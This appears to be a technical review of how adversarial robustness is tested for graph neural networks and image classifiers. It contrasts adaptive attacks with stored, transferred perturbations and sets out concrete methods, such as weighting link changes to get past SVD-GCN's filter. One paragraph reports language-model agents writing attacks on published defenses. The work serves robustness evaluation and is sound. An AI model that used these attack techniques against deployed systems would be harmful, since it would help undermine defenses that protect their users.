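4. **Repair the gradients.** Replace or remove components that block them or make them unstable, but measure the damage on the complete defense.
5. **Choose a better loss.** The loss used for training is often a poor guide for an attacker.
6. **Tune the attack.** Adjust the step size, the number of steps and the method that trains the model inside the attack.

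The fifth step matters for global attacks because an attacker with a limited budget shouldn't use it on papers the model already gets wrong. With two topics, let $m$ be the wrong topic's score minus the right one's, so the model is wrong when $m$ is positive. One change moves a paper the model already gets wrong from $m = 3$ to $m = 6$. Another moves a different paper from $m = -0.5$ to $m = 0.5$, which turns a right answer into a wrong one.

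| Loss | Gain from the lost paper | Gain from the new error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\log(1 + e^m)$ | 2.95 | 0.50 |
| Tanh margin, $\tanh(m)$ | 0.005 | 0.92 |

An attack that uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, favours the change that achieves nothing. The tanh margin levels off once a paper is clearly misclassified, so an attack that uses it directs its budget to papers near the decision boundary.

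ProGNN shows why designing an attack for a specific model can't follow a fixed procedure. ProGNN corrects the graph while it trains, so an attacker has to find changes that will still do damage after the correction.

The attack that finally worked combined planning against several trained copies (step 3), dropping a penalty with no usable gradient (step 4), and better starting points, including random restarts when PGD got stuck (step 6). Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the work as "engineering and tinkering", in contrast to the attack on SVD-GCN, which came from a mathematical insight.

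The first attempt at an adaptive attack on ProGNN worked for only one random seed. An attacker who had stopped there could honestly have reported that ProGNN withstood an adaptive attack.

### Objections

**An adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness.** The results for "Ensemble everything everywhere" show how loose that bound can be. Zhang and colleagues' attack was already adapted to the defense when it left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 32.6%, and further work lowered it to 10.9%. Nobody knows whether another month of work would lower it again. Supporters of adaptive attacks accept this and argue that the inventors of a defense carry the burden of proof, so they should try every attack they can think of before claiming robustness. Certificates provide a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that they often greatly underestimate robustness, particularly for models that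 weren't trained to be certified.

A weak adaptive attack may reveal less than a strong stored perturbation, which weakens the claim that only adaptive attacks count. Readers therefore can't judge how much to trust a result from the label "adaptive". A description of what the attackers tried and what happened each time is more useful.

**The result depends on the attacker's skill.** The inventors of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' study could attack their own work but missed attacks that outsiders found with existing tools. Inventors also have less to gain than outsiders from a successful attack. Outsiders, however, often cannot run the defense at all. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on image defenses with public code and got the code working for only 46. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions.

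Automation could make adaptive attacks less dependent on skill. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents the description and code of a defense and asked them to write an attack. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of the defenses in them, but only 13% of defenses with real research code. Another agent broke 21% of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025, and AI agents have become far better at programming since then, so the low success rates on real code no longer support the view that adaptive attacks must remain work for a few specialists.

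**Results are hard to compare.** If one defense keeps 30% accuracy after a week of attacks by experts and another keeps 40% after an afternoon, the second may well be weaker. A fixed collection avoids this problem by giving every model the same inputs, and AutoAttack at least gives every model the same procedures. But the ranking can still be misleading if one model happens to block the shared attacks and another doesn't. RobustBench sensibly reports both a standard result, which allows comparison under equal conditions, and the lowest known accuracy, which shows where the standard result overstated a model's robustness.

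Outsiders don't have the parameters of a commercial service, so they can't test it with an attack designed for the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that non-adaptive attacks matter for security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. But the owner has the parameters, and if they claim that the model is robust, they can run an adaptive attack or pay someone else to do it.

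If the owner has described the defense publicly, an outsider can act as Carlini and Wagner's third attacker, training a substitute model in the same way and transferring perturbations from it to the owner's model. If the owner keeps the defense secret too, the outsider can only query the model and try stored perturbations.

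## Whether stored perturbations reach a new kind of model

A fixed collection can expose a weak model only if at least one of its perturbations works on that model. Supporters of screening expect this often, because different models tend to share weaknesses. Critics reply that inventors usually design a new defense to stop the perturbations they already know. Both sides can be right, about different defenses, so it helps to know why perturbations transfer between models.

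### What two models must have in common

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss with respect to the input. If the budget limits the length of the change to $\epsilon$, the attacker does the most damage to the surrogate by moving the input along $g_s$. For a small change $\delta$ of this kind, the target's loss rises by about

$$g_t^\top \delta = \epsilon\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta,$$

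where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A change made for the target itself would raise the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$, so with a cosine of 0.3 the transferred change has 30% of the effect. Flipping a citation isn't a small change, but the same idea applies: both models have to react to the same parts of the input.

Stored perturbations can affect a new model even if it works differently inside from earlier ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations differ by a rotation. Any change to the raw input affects both networks equally, while a change made to one network's internal representation usually fails on the other. Stored collections alter raw inputs, either pixels or links, so their perturbations are of the kind that can transfer.

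*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links the transfer of attacks between models to how networks arrange their features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by changing others. When all the features in the training data were correlated, models trained from different random seeds arranged them similarly, and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Models trained on similar data may therefore have similar weaknesses.

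Perturbations made to fool a neural network can also lower the accuracy of classifiers that don't learn their own features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked VGG16 and tested the altered images on classifiers that see only a count of edge directions in each small block of the image. Accuracy fell by between 17% and 59% of its original value. The one-step attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did for all four of the classical classifiers, perhaps because PGD exploits details of VGG16 that the edge counts discard. However, the classifiers seem to have been trained on clean versions of the same images, so part of the drop may have occurred because they no longer recognized images they had memorized.

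Transfer fails when a defense removes what the attacker changed, as Jaccard-GCN does with links between dissimilar papers.

### Eight models attacked with each other's graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between the eight models in their study. On Cora ML, they took the strongest global attacks on each model, ran the altered graphs through all eight models, and calculated the RAUC. They did this for both evasion and poisoning, which gives 16 cases.

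In 15 of the 16 cases, the attack designed for the model did the most damage. In the other, a transferred attack did more, so the attack designed for that model can't have been the strongest possible.

Many transferred attacks were still strong. For poisoning, ProGNN and RGCN were the best sources. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried pairs of sources, this pair was the strongest or nearly the strongest against every model. Adding Soft-Median-GDC gave the best set of three, but only marginally improved on the pair. For evasion, no pair or set of three was clearly best.

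Someone short of computing time could therefore start with the poisoning graphs made against ProGNN and RGCN, and run the rest only if the new model withstands those. Evasion has no similar shortcut, but the evasion graphs take little computing time anyway.

The eight sources are not fully independent. All the models except GRAND are built on a GCN, and some of the attacks are also related. Meta-PGD worked well against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC only when it started from a perturbation already found for ProGNN, and the attack on ProGNN had started from one found for the GCN. The results show how well perturbations transfer within this group, but they may transfer differently to a model built on another principle.

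### How the attack on SVD-GCN got through the filter

SVD-GCN shows how a model can resist the other models' graphs and still be very weak. Its filter works on the table of links, $A$. Each row lists one paper's links, so on Cora ML it can be treated as a point in a space with 2,485 dimensions, one per paper. The defense finds the $r$ strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest:

$$A = U \Sigma V^\top \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top.$$

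Mujkanovic and colleagues used $r = 50$. Geometrically, the filter projects every point onto a space with only 50 dimensions.

Adding a link between papers $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ by one unit along dimension $j$, and point $j$ along dimension $i$. The filter keeps only the part of each move that lies within the 50-dimensional space. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the directions that span this space, the share of a move along dimension $j$ that survives is

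$$P_{jj}, \quad\text{where}\quad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ always add up to $r$, so on Cora ML they average 50/2,485, or about 2%. By this measure, a false link between two randomly chosen papers loses about 98% of its weight. Nettack doesn't account for the filter, so it uses most of its budget on links that the filter almost removes.

The entries are far from equal, though. The strongest patterns are concentrated on a few papers, mostly ones with many links, and a false link between two of these papers is largely preserved.

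Ordinary gradient attacks have a different problem. The patterns can shift a lot after a small change to the table, which makes gradients computed through the filter unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided computing them:

1. They calculated the directions $v_k$ from the clean graph and kept them fixed.
2. They gave each possible link the weight $W_{ij} = (P_{ii} + P_{jj})/2$, an estimate of how much of it would survive.
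3. While planning the attack, they replaced the filtered version of the altered table, $A + \delta A$, with the filtered clean table plus $\delta A \circ W$, in which each change is multiplied by its weight.
4. They chose changes using the gradient of this simpler expression.
5. They tested the resulting graph on the unmodified SVD-GCN.

For example, suppose two heavily cited papers have survival shares of 0.9 and 0.7, and two obscure papers have shares of 0.02 each. A link between the heavily cited papers has a weight of 0.8, and a link between the obscure papers has a weight of 0.02. The attack will choose the second link only if, at full strength, it would do more than 40 times as much damage as the first.

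The method assumes that the attack doesn't change the main directions much, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this held in practice. The weights also work without gradients. For Nettack, the team added $\log W_{ij}$ to the score of each link, and for the brute-force search they skipped links with a weight below 0.2.

SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% and 9% in the two global settings, with budgets of 2.5% of links for poisoning and 5% for evasion. Random guessing among the seven topics would be right about 14% of the time. Even FGA, which was weak against every other defense, worked well against SVD-GCN.

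The SVD-GCN paper had tried an adaptive attack. It took the changes Nettack had chosen and replaced their strongest patterns with those of the clean graph. This produced a table full of fractional values, which an attacker who can only add and delete a few links could not create. The attack damaged the model, but less than the later attack, which stayed within the budget.

Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that SVD-GCN would have partly passed a unit test that left out the graphs made against it, and the filter also explains why. Attackers of the other models had no reason to prefer links between heavily linked papers, and they tended to choose papers with fewer links than average. The filter would therefore have removed nearly all the weight of most of their changes.

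### What the successful changes looked like

The table compares the links that attackers added or deleted for each defense with those in attacks on the plain GCN.

| Defense | Links changed in the strongest attacks |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Papers that share at least some words, but are on different topics as often as with the GCN |
| SVD-GCN | Papers with very many links, near the centre of the network |
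| GNNGuard | Papers with very similar words; more deletions |
| GRAND | Papers whose words differ at least as much as with the GCN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | More papers on the same topic; more deletions |

The row for Jaccard-GCN shows that its filter does little to limit an attacker. Enough pairs of papers on different topics share a few words that the attacker can still add the most harmful links.

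Some of these requirements conflict. An attack on GRAND can add links between very different papers, which GNNGuard would mostly ignore. An attack on GNNGuard adds links between similar papers, but those papers may have few other links, in which case the added links lose most of their weight in SVD-GCN. One altered graph could mix several kinds of change, but each would then get only part of the budget.

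### Whether defended models make better surrogates

There is much more evidence on the choice of surrogate for image models. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. They picked one model at random from each tenth of the ranking and used each as the surrogate for nine attacks on all the other defended models. For each attack, they correlated the surrogate's robustness with the damage its perturbations did.

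The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's robustness matters little. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment found no consistent link, but it could have missed a moderate one.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) finds that adversarially trained models produce perturbations that transfer better. This seems to contradict Fenaux and colleagues' ranking, but that ranking compares defended surrogates with each other, while Awad and colleagues compared defended surrogates with undefended ones. They trained four small networks with and without adversarial training and used them to attack eight larger networks, also trained both ways.

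Fenaux and colleagues also made this second comparison, in a separate experiment. The table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost on ImageNet. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over nine attacks, using a defended surrogate from the middle of their ranking.

| Surrogate | Target | Fenaux and colleagues, budget 4/255 | Awad and colleagues, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
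| Undefended | Undefended | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Defended | Undefended | 8.2 | 51.7 |
| Undefended | Defended | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Defended | Defended | 4.2 | 51.2 |

Both studies found, as Djilani and colleagues had, that attacks from defended surrogates work better against defended targets. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended models by 4.6 points, compared with 17.2 points for the best attack from a defended surrogate.

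The studies disagree about undefended targets, perhaps because they allowed perturbations of different sizes. Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as Fenaux and colleagues did, and eight times as large as the 2/255 used to train their own defended models. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. With perturbations of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, its attack fooled undefended targets 76% of the time when it used a defended surrogate and 44% when it used an undefended one. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the undefended surrogate did better, with a success rate of 84%, compared with 29% and 25% for two defended surrogates. These two experiments also used different datasets, so they don't establish that perturbation size caused the reversal.

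A large budget also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that changes of 16/255 can spoil the content of an image, so that many models fail on it even if they share no particular weakness. They prefer 4/255 for measuring transfer.

The attack's settings also matter. Many transfer attacks randomly resize and pad the image at each step, which usually helps the perturbation work on other models. Jiang and Chen found that on ImageNet this raised the success rate of perturbations made on the undefended surrogate by about 15 points, but lowered it by about 10 for those made on the defended one. A collection built with the same default settings for every surrogate may therefore contain unnecessarily weak perturbations from the defended ones.

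### Families of defenses

Wang and colleagues tested whether defenses built for the same purpose share weaknesses. They studied purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, while others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images.

Standard PGD on the classifier alone got past most purifiers only occasionally. Wang and colleagues then ran PGD through both the classifier and DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier, and tested the perturbed inputs on eight other purifiers. The attack's success rate averaged 80% across these eight purifiers and the undefended classifier. The table shows how much the success rate depended on the surrogate.

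| Target purifier | Made through DDIM | Made through a mean filter | Made through Gaussian noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 94.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 63.6% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 91.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% |

Perturbations that survive a simple blur often don't survive a diffusion model, while those made to survive DDIM usually survive the blur too. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak purifier leaves the attacker many usable pixels, and a stronger one then removes many of the changes to those pixels. Similarly, SVD-GCN's filter removed changes that had worked on other graph models.

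The 80% is probably higher than an outsider would achieve, because all the purifiers passed their images to the same ResNet-50 and the attacker had its parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier, but a real target would probably use a different classifier.

Adversarially trained classifiers also shared weaknesses, though less. At 4/255, PGD perturbations made on one classifier fooled another about 6% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% for white-box attacks on the same networks. Perturbations did not transfer reliably even between networks with the same architecture. Those made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the undefended one 5.6% of the time.

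A fixed collection can be useful for testing a new defense that is similar to those it already covers. If the defense is based on a new idea, the collection may not cover anything similar. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarially trained graph networks, partly because a tailored poisoning attack would have to account for the many attacks that run during a single training, which takes a great deal of computation.

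### Different architectures and different data

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested how transfer depends on architecture and data by attacking five deepfake detectors with three methods. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate and target had the same architecture and 89.8% when they did not. On images from a second dataset, the rates were 65.1% and 66.7%, so architecture no longer made much difference.

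These last two rates need careful interpretation. All the detectors had trained on the first dataset, so the experiment tested the effect of unfamiliar images, not of an attacker with different training data. The detectors were also much less accurate on the second dataset even without an attack, and the success rate includes images they would have misclassified anyway.

The same study shows that a model can do well on familiar perturbations and badly on others. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on perturbations from all three attacks and all five architectures. On the first dataset, this reduced the average success rate of attacks from other architectures from 68.7% to 6.2%. On the second dataset, the rate hardly changed (55.8% to 57.0%). A fixed collection containing only perturbed images from the first dataset would have made these detectors look very robust.

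Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied the factors separately. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They perturbed 2,000 fake images with two attacks on each detector, producing a stored collection of 240,000 images.

The most important similarity between models depended on the attack. With a version of AutoAttack, sharing an architecture raised the success rate by 22 points. With an attack that also had to work on slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, the largest effects came from sharing the pretraining (21 points) and the training images (19 points). A collection that varies only the architecture could therefore miss much of the variation that affects whether an attack succeeds.

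An average over surrogates understates how often such a collection fools a target. For a typical target, the average success rate over all the other detectors was 7% for the first attack and 20% for the second. Mamede and colleagues then excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of the target's fake images. When they counted a success if any remaining perturbation fooled the target, the rate was 64%. Each image in this test had 60 or 80 stored versions, made with two attacks on 30 or 40 surrogates.

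That result supports screening, since dissimilar surrogates together exposed most of the weakness that single ones missed. It also shows how much the surrogates overlapped in the images on which they fooled the target. If 30 surrogates each fooled it on an independent random 10% of images, together they would fool it on about 96%.

### What makes a collection diverse

The number of stored inputs says little about diversity. For images, let $E_s$ be the set of images on which perturbations from source $s$ fool the tested model. The share of $N$ images that the whole collection covers is

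$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\left|\bigcup_s E_s\right|.$$

A new source raises the coverage only if it fools the model on images that the existing sources miss. The condition is stricter for global attacks on graphs, where only the most damaging graph counts, so a new source helps only if one of its graphs does more damage than all the others at the same budget.

A diverse collection therefore needs perturbations made against models that resist attack in different ways. For graphs, these should include models that filter by words, filter by network structure, or take medians, as well as adversarially trained models. Attacking five more defenses that delete links between dissimilar papers would add many graphs but few new kinds of change. An image collection needs defended and undefended surrogates, attack settings chosen for each, and variation in the training data. Both kinds of collection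 should use several sources of test data, and Mujkanovic and colleagues' two similar citation networks fall short of this.

Even a diverse collection may contain nothing that gets past a new filter, but the tester can often check this. If a defense cleans the graph before using it, the tester can count how many of the stored changes remain. Suppose the attacker changed 5% of the links and the filter undoes 95% of those changes. The network then receives a graph with only 0.25% of its links changed, so its good result is little evidence of how it would perform if an attacker changed 5% of the links in ways that survive the filter.

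## What happened when models that passed were attacked directly

If doing well on stored perturbations is good evidence of robustness, models that do well should also withstand attacks designed for them. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful evidence on this for graphs, because it reports results for the same models under both transferred and direct attacks. All eight defenses compared below beat the GCN under transferred attacks, but about two thirds of their average lead disappeared under direct ones. No such comparison exists for the defenses CSGNN and GPromptShield, because their inventors tested them on the unit test's own graphs but did not design an attack for either.

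### CSGNN

*Resilient Graph Neural Networks* presents CSGNN, which updates the table of links as well as the papers' features in every layer. The update to the table is contractive. If $A$ is the clean table and $A_*$ the altered one, a layer $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\lVert \Psi(A) - \Psi(A_*) \rVert_1 \le \lVert A - A_* \rVert_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences between entries. The attacker's changes to the table therefore can't grow from one layer to the next. This is not a certificate, because even a small remaining difference might change a paper's predicted topic. A layer that did nothing to the table would satisfy the inequality too.

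The CSGNN paper reports training the model on the unit test's poisoning graphs and plots its accuracy relative to the GCN's. CSGNN did better than the other defenses in the comparison, and the paper concludes that this "further highlights the robustness" of the model. It also says that a defense and an adaptive attack on it should ideally be developed together, but that designing such an attack is rarely straightforward, which is partly why it uses the unit test. However, the unit test can't replace an adaptive attack, because none of its graphs was designed to attack CSGNN.

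CSGNN did much worse on a different fixed collection. Its developers tested it against two attacks from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark that add nodes to a graph after training, using ten altered graphs for each attack. On Cora, its accuracy fell from 74% to between 49% and 50%. On Citeseer, it fell from 73% to 33% under one attack and 30% under the other. The developers acknowledge that performance "suffers quite badly" and suggest that CSGNN may need a different training procedure to withstand evasion attacks.

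They did not run a GCN on these graphs, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. In a similar test on Citeseer by Hou and colleagues, a GCN's accuracy fell from 75% to 28%. The two tests used different altered graphs, but CSGNN's 30% to 33% is not obviously better than an undefended model's accuracy would be. The unit test could not have detected this weakness, because its attackers only add and delete links between existing papers.

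### GPromptShield

Song and colleagues designed GPromptShield for graph networks that someone else has already trained. The user leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a few vectors, called prompts, to add to the nodes' features. One of its two versions learns separate prompts for papers with few links, papers that differ from their neighbours, and papers with suspicious links. The other trains an MLP on the papers' words alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels when learning the prompts.

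Song and colleagues tested both on the stored poisoning graphs made against four older defenses and called these tests adaptive attacks. By their own definition, an adaptive attacker knows every detail of the defender's model. The attackers who made these graphs knew the four older defenses in that way but knew nothing about GPromptShield, so these are transfer attacks against GPromptShield.

In one experiment on Cora ML, the user had ten labeled papers per topic. The MLP-based version classified 66% to 68% of papers correctly on the four sets of graphs, while four existing prompt methods ranged from 20% to 55%. The version with separate prompts classified 44% to 48% correctly, and three of the four existing methods beat it on the graphs made against SVD-GCN.

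The comparison includes neither a GCN nor an MLP, so it can't show whether GPromptShield passed the unit test in the usual sense. The missing MLP matters more here because the more successful version learns from an MLP's answers, which don't change when the links do. Much of its stability may therefore come from the papers' words. Song and colleagues conclude that their method is outstandingly robust to both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks, but their results support this only for non-adaptive attacks.

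### RUNG and eight matched comparisons

Hou and colleagues began with defenses that replace the average over a paper's neighbours with something closer to a median. SoftMedian uses the same softened median as Soft-Median-GDC. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN solve nearly the same problem, although they look different.

In an ordinary average, a neighbour pulls the paper's vector towards its own with a strength proportional to the distance between them, so a false link to a very different paper does a lot of damage. In the median-like defenses, every neighbour pulls equally hard, whatever its distance. This limits the effect of a single false link, but ten of them can still pull ten times as hard as one.

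RUNG, the defense that Hou and colleagues propose, makes the pull weaker as the distance grows:

$$\text{pull}(y) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{y}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the value used, a neighbour at distance 1 has a weight of 0.67, and a neighbour at distance 4 has no effect. An attacker can respond by linking papers that are more alike, as the attacks on RUNG did.

Each model was attacked with PGD after training. The direct attack used gradients computed through the model being tested, while the transferred attack used perturbations made on a two-layer GCN. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML with 10% of the links changed, averaged over five splits, and each model's lead over the GCN in percentage points.

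| Model | Clean | Transferred attack | Direct attack | Lead, transferred | Lead, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0% | 70.6% | 69.6% | – | – |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 72.7% | 69.1% | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| ProGNN | 85.6% | 72.8% | 71.0% | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 74.1% | 68.3% | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| GRAND | 86.1% | 76.4% | 70.7% | +5.8 | +1.1 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 78.1% | 70.2% | +7.5 | +0.6 |
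| SoftMedian | 85.0% | 79.0% | 75.5% | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2% | 79.7% | 72.9% | +9.1 | +3.3 |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 82.9% | 75.7% | +12.3 | +6.1 |

All eight defenses would have passed a test that used only the transferred perturbations, where they led the GCN by an average of 6.4 points. Under direct attack, their average lead fell to 2.1 points. Jaccard-GCN and RGCN fell behind the GCN, and ProGNN, GRAND and GNNGuard kept leads of less than 1.5 points.

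The transferred results were still somewhat informative. The four defenses that did best on them kept an average lead of 4.0 points under direct attack, compared with 0.2 points for the other four. Among the top four, GNNGuard lost almost all of its lead. The other three, RUNG, TWIRLS and SoftMedian, work on related principles, so the pattern may reflect one family of defenses more than transferred attacks in general.

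Leads among the top-ranked models also shrank by different amounts. RUNG was almost four points ahead of SoftMedian under the transferred attack, but the difference under direct attack was 0.2 points, well within the variation between splits.

RUNG's advantage and the gap between the two kinds of test are both clearer at larger budgets. With 40% of the links changed, RUNG kept 77.9% accuracy under the transferred attack. Under the direct attack it kept 65.1%, while SoftMedian fell to 58.1%. An MLP that ignores the links gets 65.0%, so RUNG gains almost nothing from them under direct attack at this budget.

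On Citeseer, the transferred attack barely changed RUNG's accuracy, which was 74.3% on the clean graph and 74.1% with 40% of the links changed. The direct attack lowered it to 65.3%, below the MLP's 67.7%, so a test using only the transferred attack would make RUNG look more robust than it is.

Perturbations made against a single undefended surrogate are an easier test than the unit test, which uses graphs perturbed to attack eight models. Hou and colleagues therefore also followed the unit test's procedure, making new perturbations against each of the other models and testing RUNG on them. None of these did as much damage as the direct attack. Perturbations made against a second copy of RUNG with different trained weights came close, but a collection assembled before RUNG existed could not have included them.

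RUNG did well on transferred attacks and kept a real advantage when its inventors attacked it directly. The advantage also held on the network of 170,000 papers, where a direct attack on 10% of the links left RUNG with 61% accuracy and the GCN with 42%.

However, the direct attacks may not have been the strongest possible. Hou and colleagues used PGD for both poisoning and evasion, although Mujkanovic and colleagues usually found Metattack or Meta-PGD stronger for poisoning. RUNG's pull is exactly zero beyond the threshold, so a gradient attack gets no guidance from links in that region. PGD did move towards links between similar papers, so it adapted at least partly to the defense. A more carefully designed attack might lower RUNG's accuracy further.

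### Results that global transfer tests miss

RUNG and SoftMedian had similar accuracies at a 10% budget, but they differed greatly in how well they protected individual papers. Hou and colleagues also ran direct local attacks on Cora ML, letting the attacker make up to 1.5 times as many changes as the target had links. RUNG classified 69% of the targets correctly, TWIRLS 21%, SoftMedian 8% and the GCN none. A collection of global attacks would not have shown this difference between RUNG and SoftMedian, even if every graph in it had been made specifically for the model being tested.

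ElasticGNN shows how a missing direct attack can distort a comparison. Hou and colleagues could not work out how to attack it adaptively, because it represents links in an unusual way. When they compared defenses under direct local attacks, they tested ElasticGNN with the unit test's procedure instead. It appeared about as robust as SoftMedian and TWIRLS, but those two had faced a harder test, so ElasticGNN may be weaker than they are.

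Testers are most likely to fall back on stored perturbations in place of adaptive attacks when a defense is complicated, but a complicated defense is also more likely to resist stored perturbations for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

### Leads on a stored graph and under direct attack

Some older defenses have also been tested both on stored graphs and by direct attack. The CSGNN paper compared its model with several others on the stored Metattack graphs from the ProGNN paper, and Hou and colleagues attacked four of those models directly. The table gives both sets of results as each model's lead over the GCN, in percentage points, when the attacker changes 20% of the links.

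| Defense | Lead on the stored graph (Cora) | Lead under direct attack (Cora ML) |
|---|---|---|
| GARNET | +21.8 | +5.5 |
| CSGNN | +17.9 | Not attacked |
| ProGNN | +13.8 | +2.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | +6.2 | −0.9 |
| RGCN | −0.3 | −1.1 |

GARNET builds a new set of links from the main patterns in the altered graph. It lost only about one point of accuracy on the stored graph compared with the clean one, while the GCN lost 24. GARNET lost almost 18 points when it was attacked directly.

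The comparison is rough because the stored graph tests poisoning while the direct attacks test evasion, the two papers trained and tuned their models separately, and GARNET's result on the stored graph comes from its inventors. These differences could explain some of the change in each lead. But the leads of GARNET, ProGNN and Jaccard-GCN all shrank by 7 to 16 points, much more than the usual variation between training runs. RGCN failed both on the stored graph and under direct attack.

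CSGNN's lead over the GCN on the stored graph is between GARNET's and ProGNN's. If a direct attack reduced it by as much as either of theirs, CSGNN would still beat the GCN by about 2 to 6 points, which is far less than on the stored graph. Only attacking CSGNN directly can show whether this estimate is roughly right.

Testing on stored graphs may also have led to the wrong design choice. In the recommended version of CSGNN, the updates to the links are contractive, but the updates to the papers' features are not forced to be. This version scored 74.5% on the stored Cora graph with 25% of the links changed, while a version with both updates contractive scored 72.3%. However, the recommended version has a weaker mathematical guarantee, and an attacker who knows the model might be able to exploit that.

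### ProGAP and the target of an adaptive attack

In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for both kinds of attack on their defense, ProGAP. ProGAP uses a detector of false links that they train on one graph and reuse on others. On a new graph, they keep the detector fixed and learn prompts for papers with few links or dissimilar neighbours. ProGAP then deletes every link that scores below a threshold and trains a classifier on the remaining graph.

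Under non-adaptive attacks, ProGAP had the highest accuracy in 22 of 28 tests, four of which used clean graphs. Xue and colleagues then ran poisoning attacks that they describe as adaptive. The table compares accuracy under Metattack, with 25% of the links changed, to accuracy under these adaptive attacks.

| Network | GCN, Metattack | ProGAP, Metattack | GCN, "adaptive" | ProGAP, "adaptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
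| Citeseer | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.6% | 67.7% |
| Cora ML | 60.0% | 78.6% | 64.8% | 75.6% |
| PubMed | 70.5% | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |

ProGAP's accuracy hardly changes between the two kinds of attack. If the later attacks were designed for ProGAP, this would be some of the best evidence that a graph defense can pass a transfer test and then withstand a direct attack.

The paper is unclear about whether ProGAP was attacked directly. It introduces the experiment as attacks "targeting classical defenses", which would make it another transfer test for ProGAP, but it concludes that ProGAP is robust even when attackers have complete information about it. These statements describe different experiments. The paper also gives no budget for the attacks.

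The GCN's results are a further reason for caution. On PubMed, the supposedly adaptive attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 84.0% to 82.5%, while Metattack had lowered it by more than 13. An attack that barely affects an undefended model is a weak test of a defended one. But on Citeseer the GCN lost more accuracy than it had under Metattack, so the attacks seem to have differed greatly in strength between datasets.

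One of the baselines, GRAND, may also have failed to train. It classified 27.8% of the Cora ML papers correctly under both evasion and poisoning, with almost no variation between runs. A model that assigned every paper to the same topic would produce this pattern. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GRAND was among the better defenses in some settings, so its low score here probably doesn't reflect a successful attack.

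An attack on ProGAP itself would have to deal with its deletion step, which blocks gradients just as the filters in older defenses do. Xue and colleagues could settle the matter by stating which model supplied the gradients and how many links the attacker could change, and by releasing the altered graphs. Other researchers could then count the changes and see how many ProGAP deletes.

### When the choice of attack changes the result

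Even a direct comparison between defenses can depend on which attack the tester runs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* re-examined seven attacks and eight defenses in more than 400,000 runs and found that the relative strength of the attacks varied greatly between settings.

In one of its poisoning tests with GraphSAGE, another common graph network, FGA lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and SGA, a different gradient attack, by 7.7. In another test with GraphSAGE, FGA lowered accuracy by only 6.9 points and SGA by 15.2. In a test with a third kind of network, GIN, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 14.8 points, depending on the attack.

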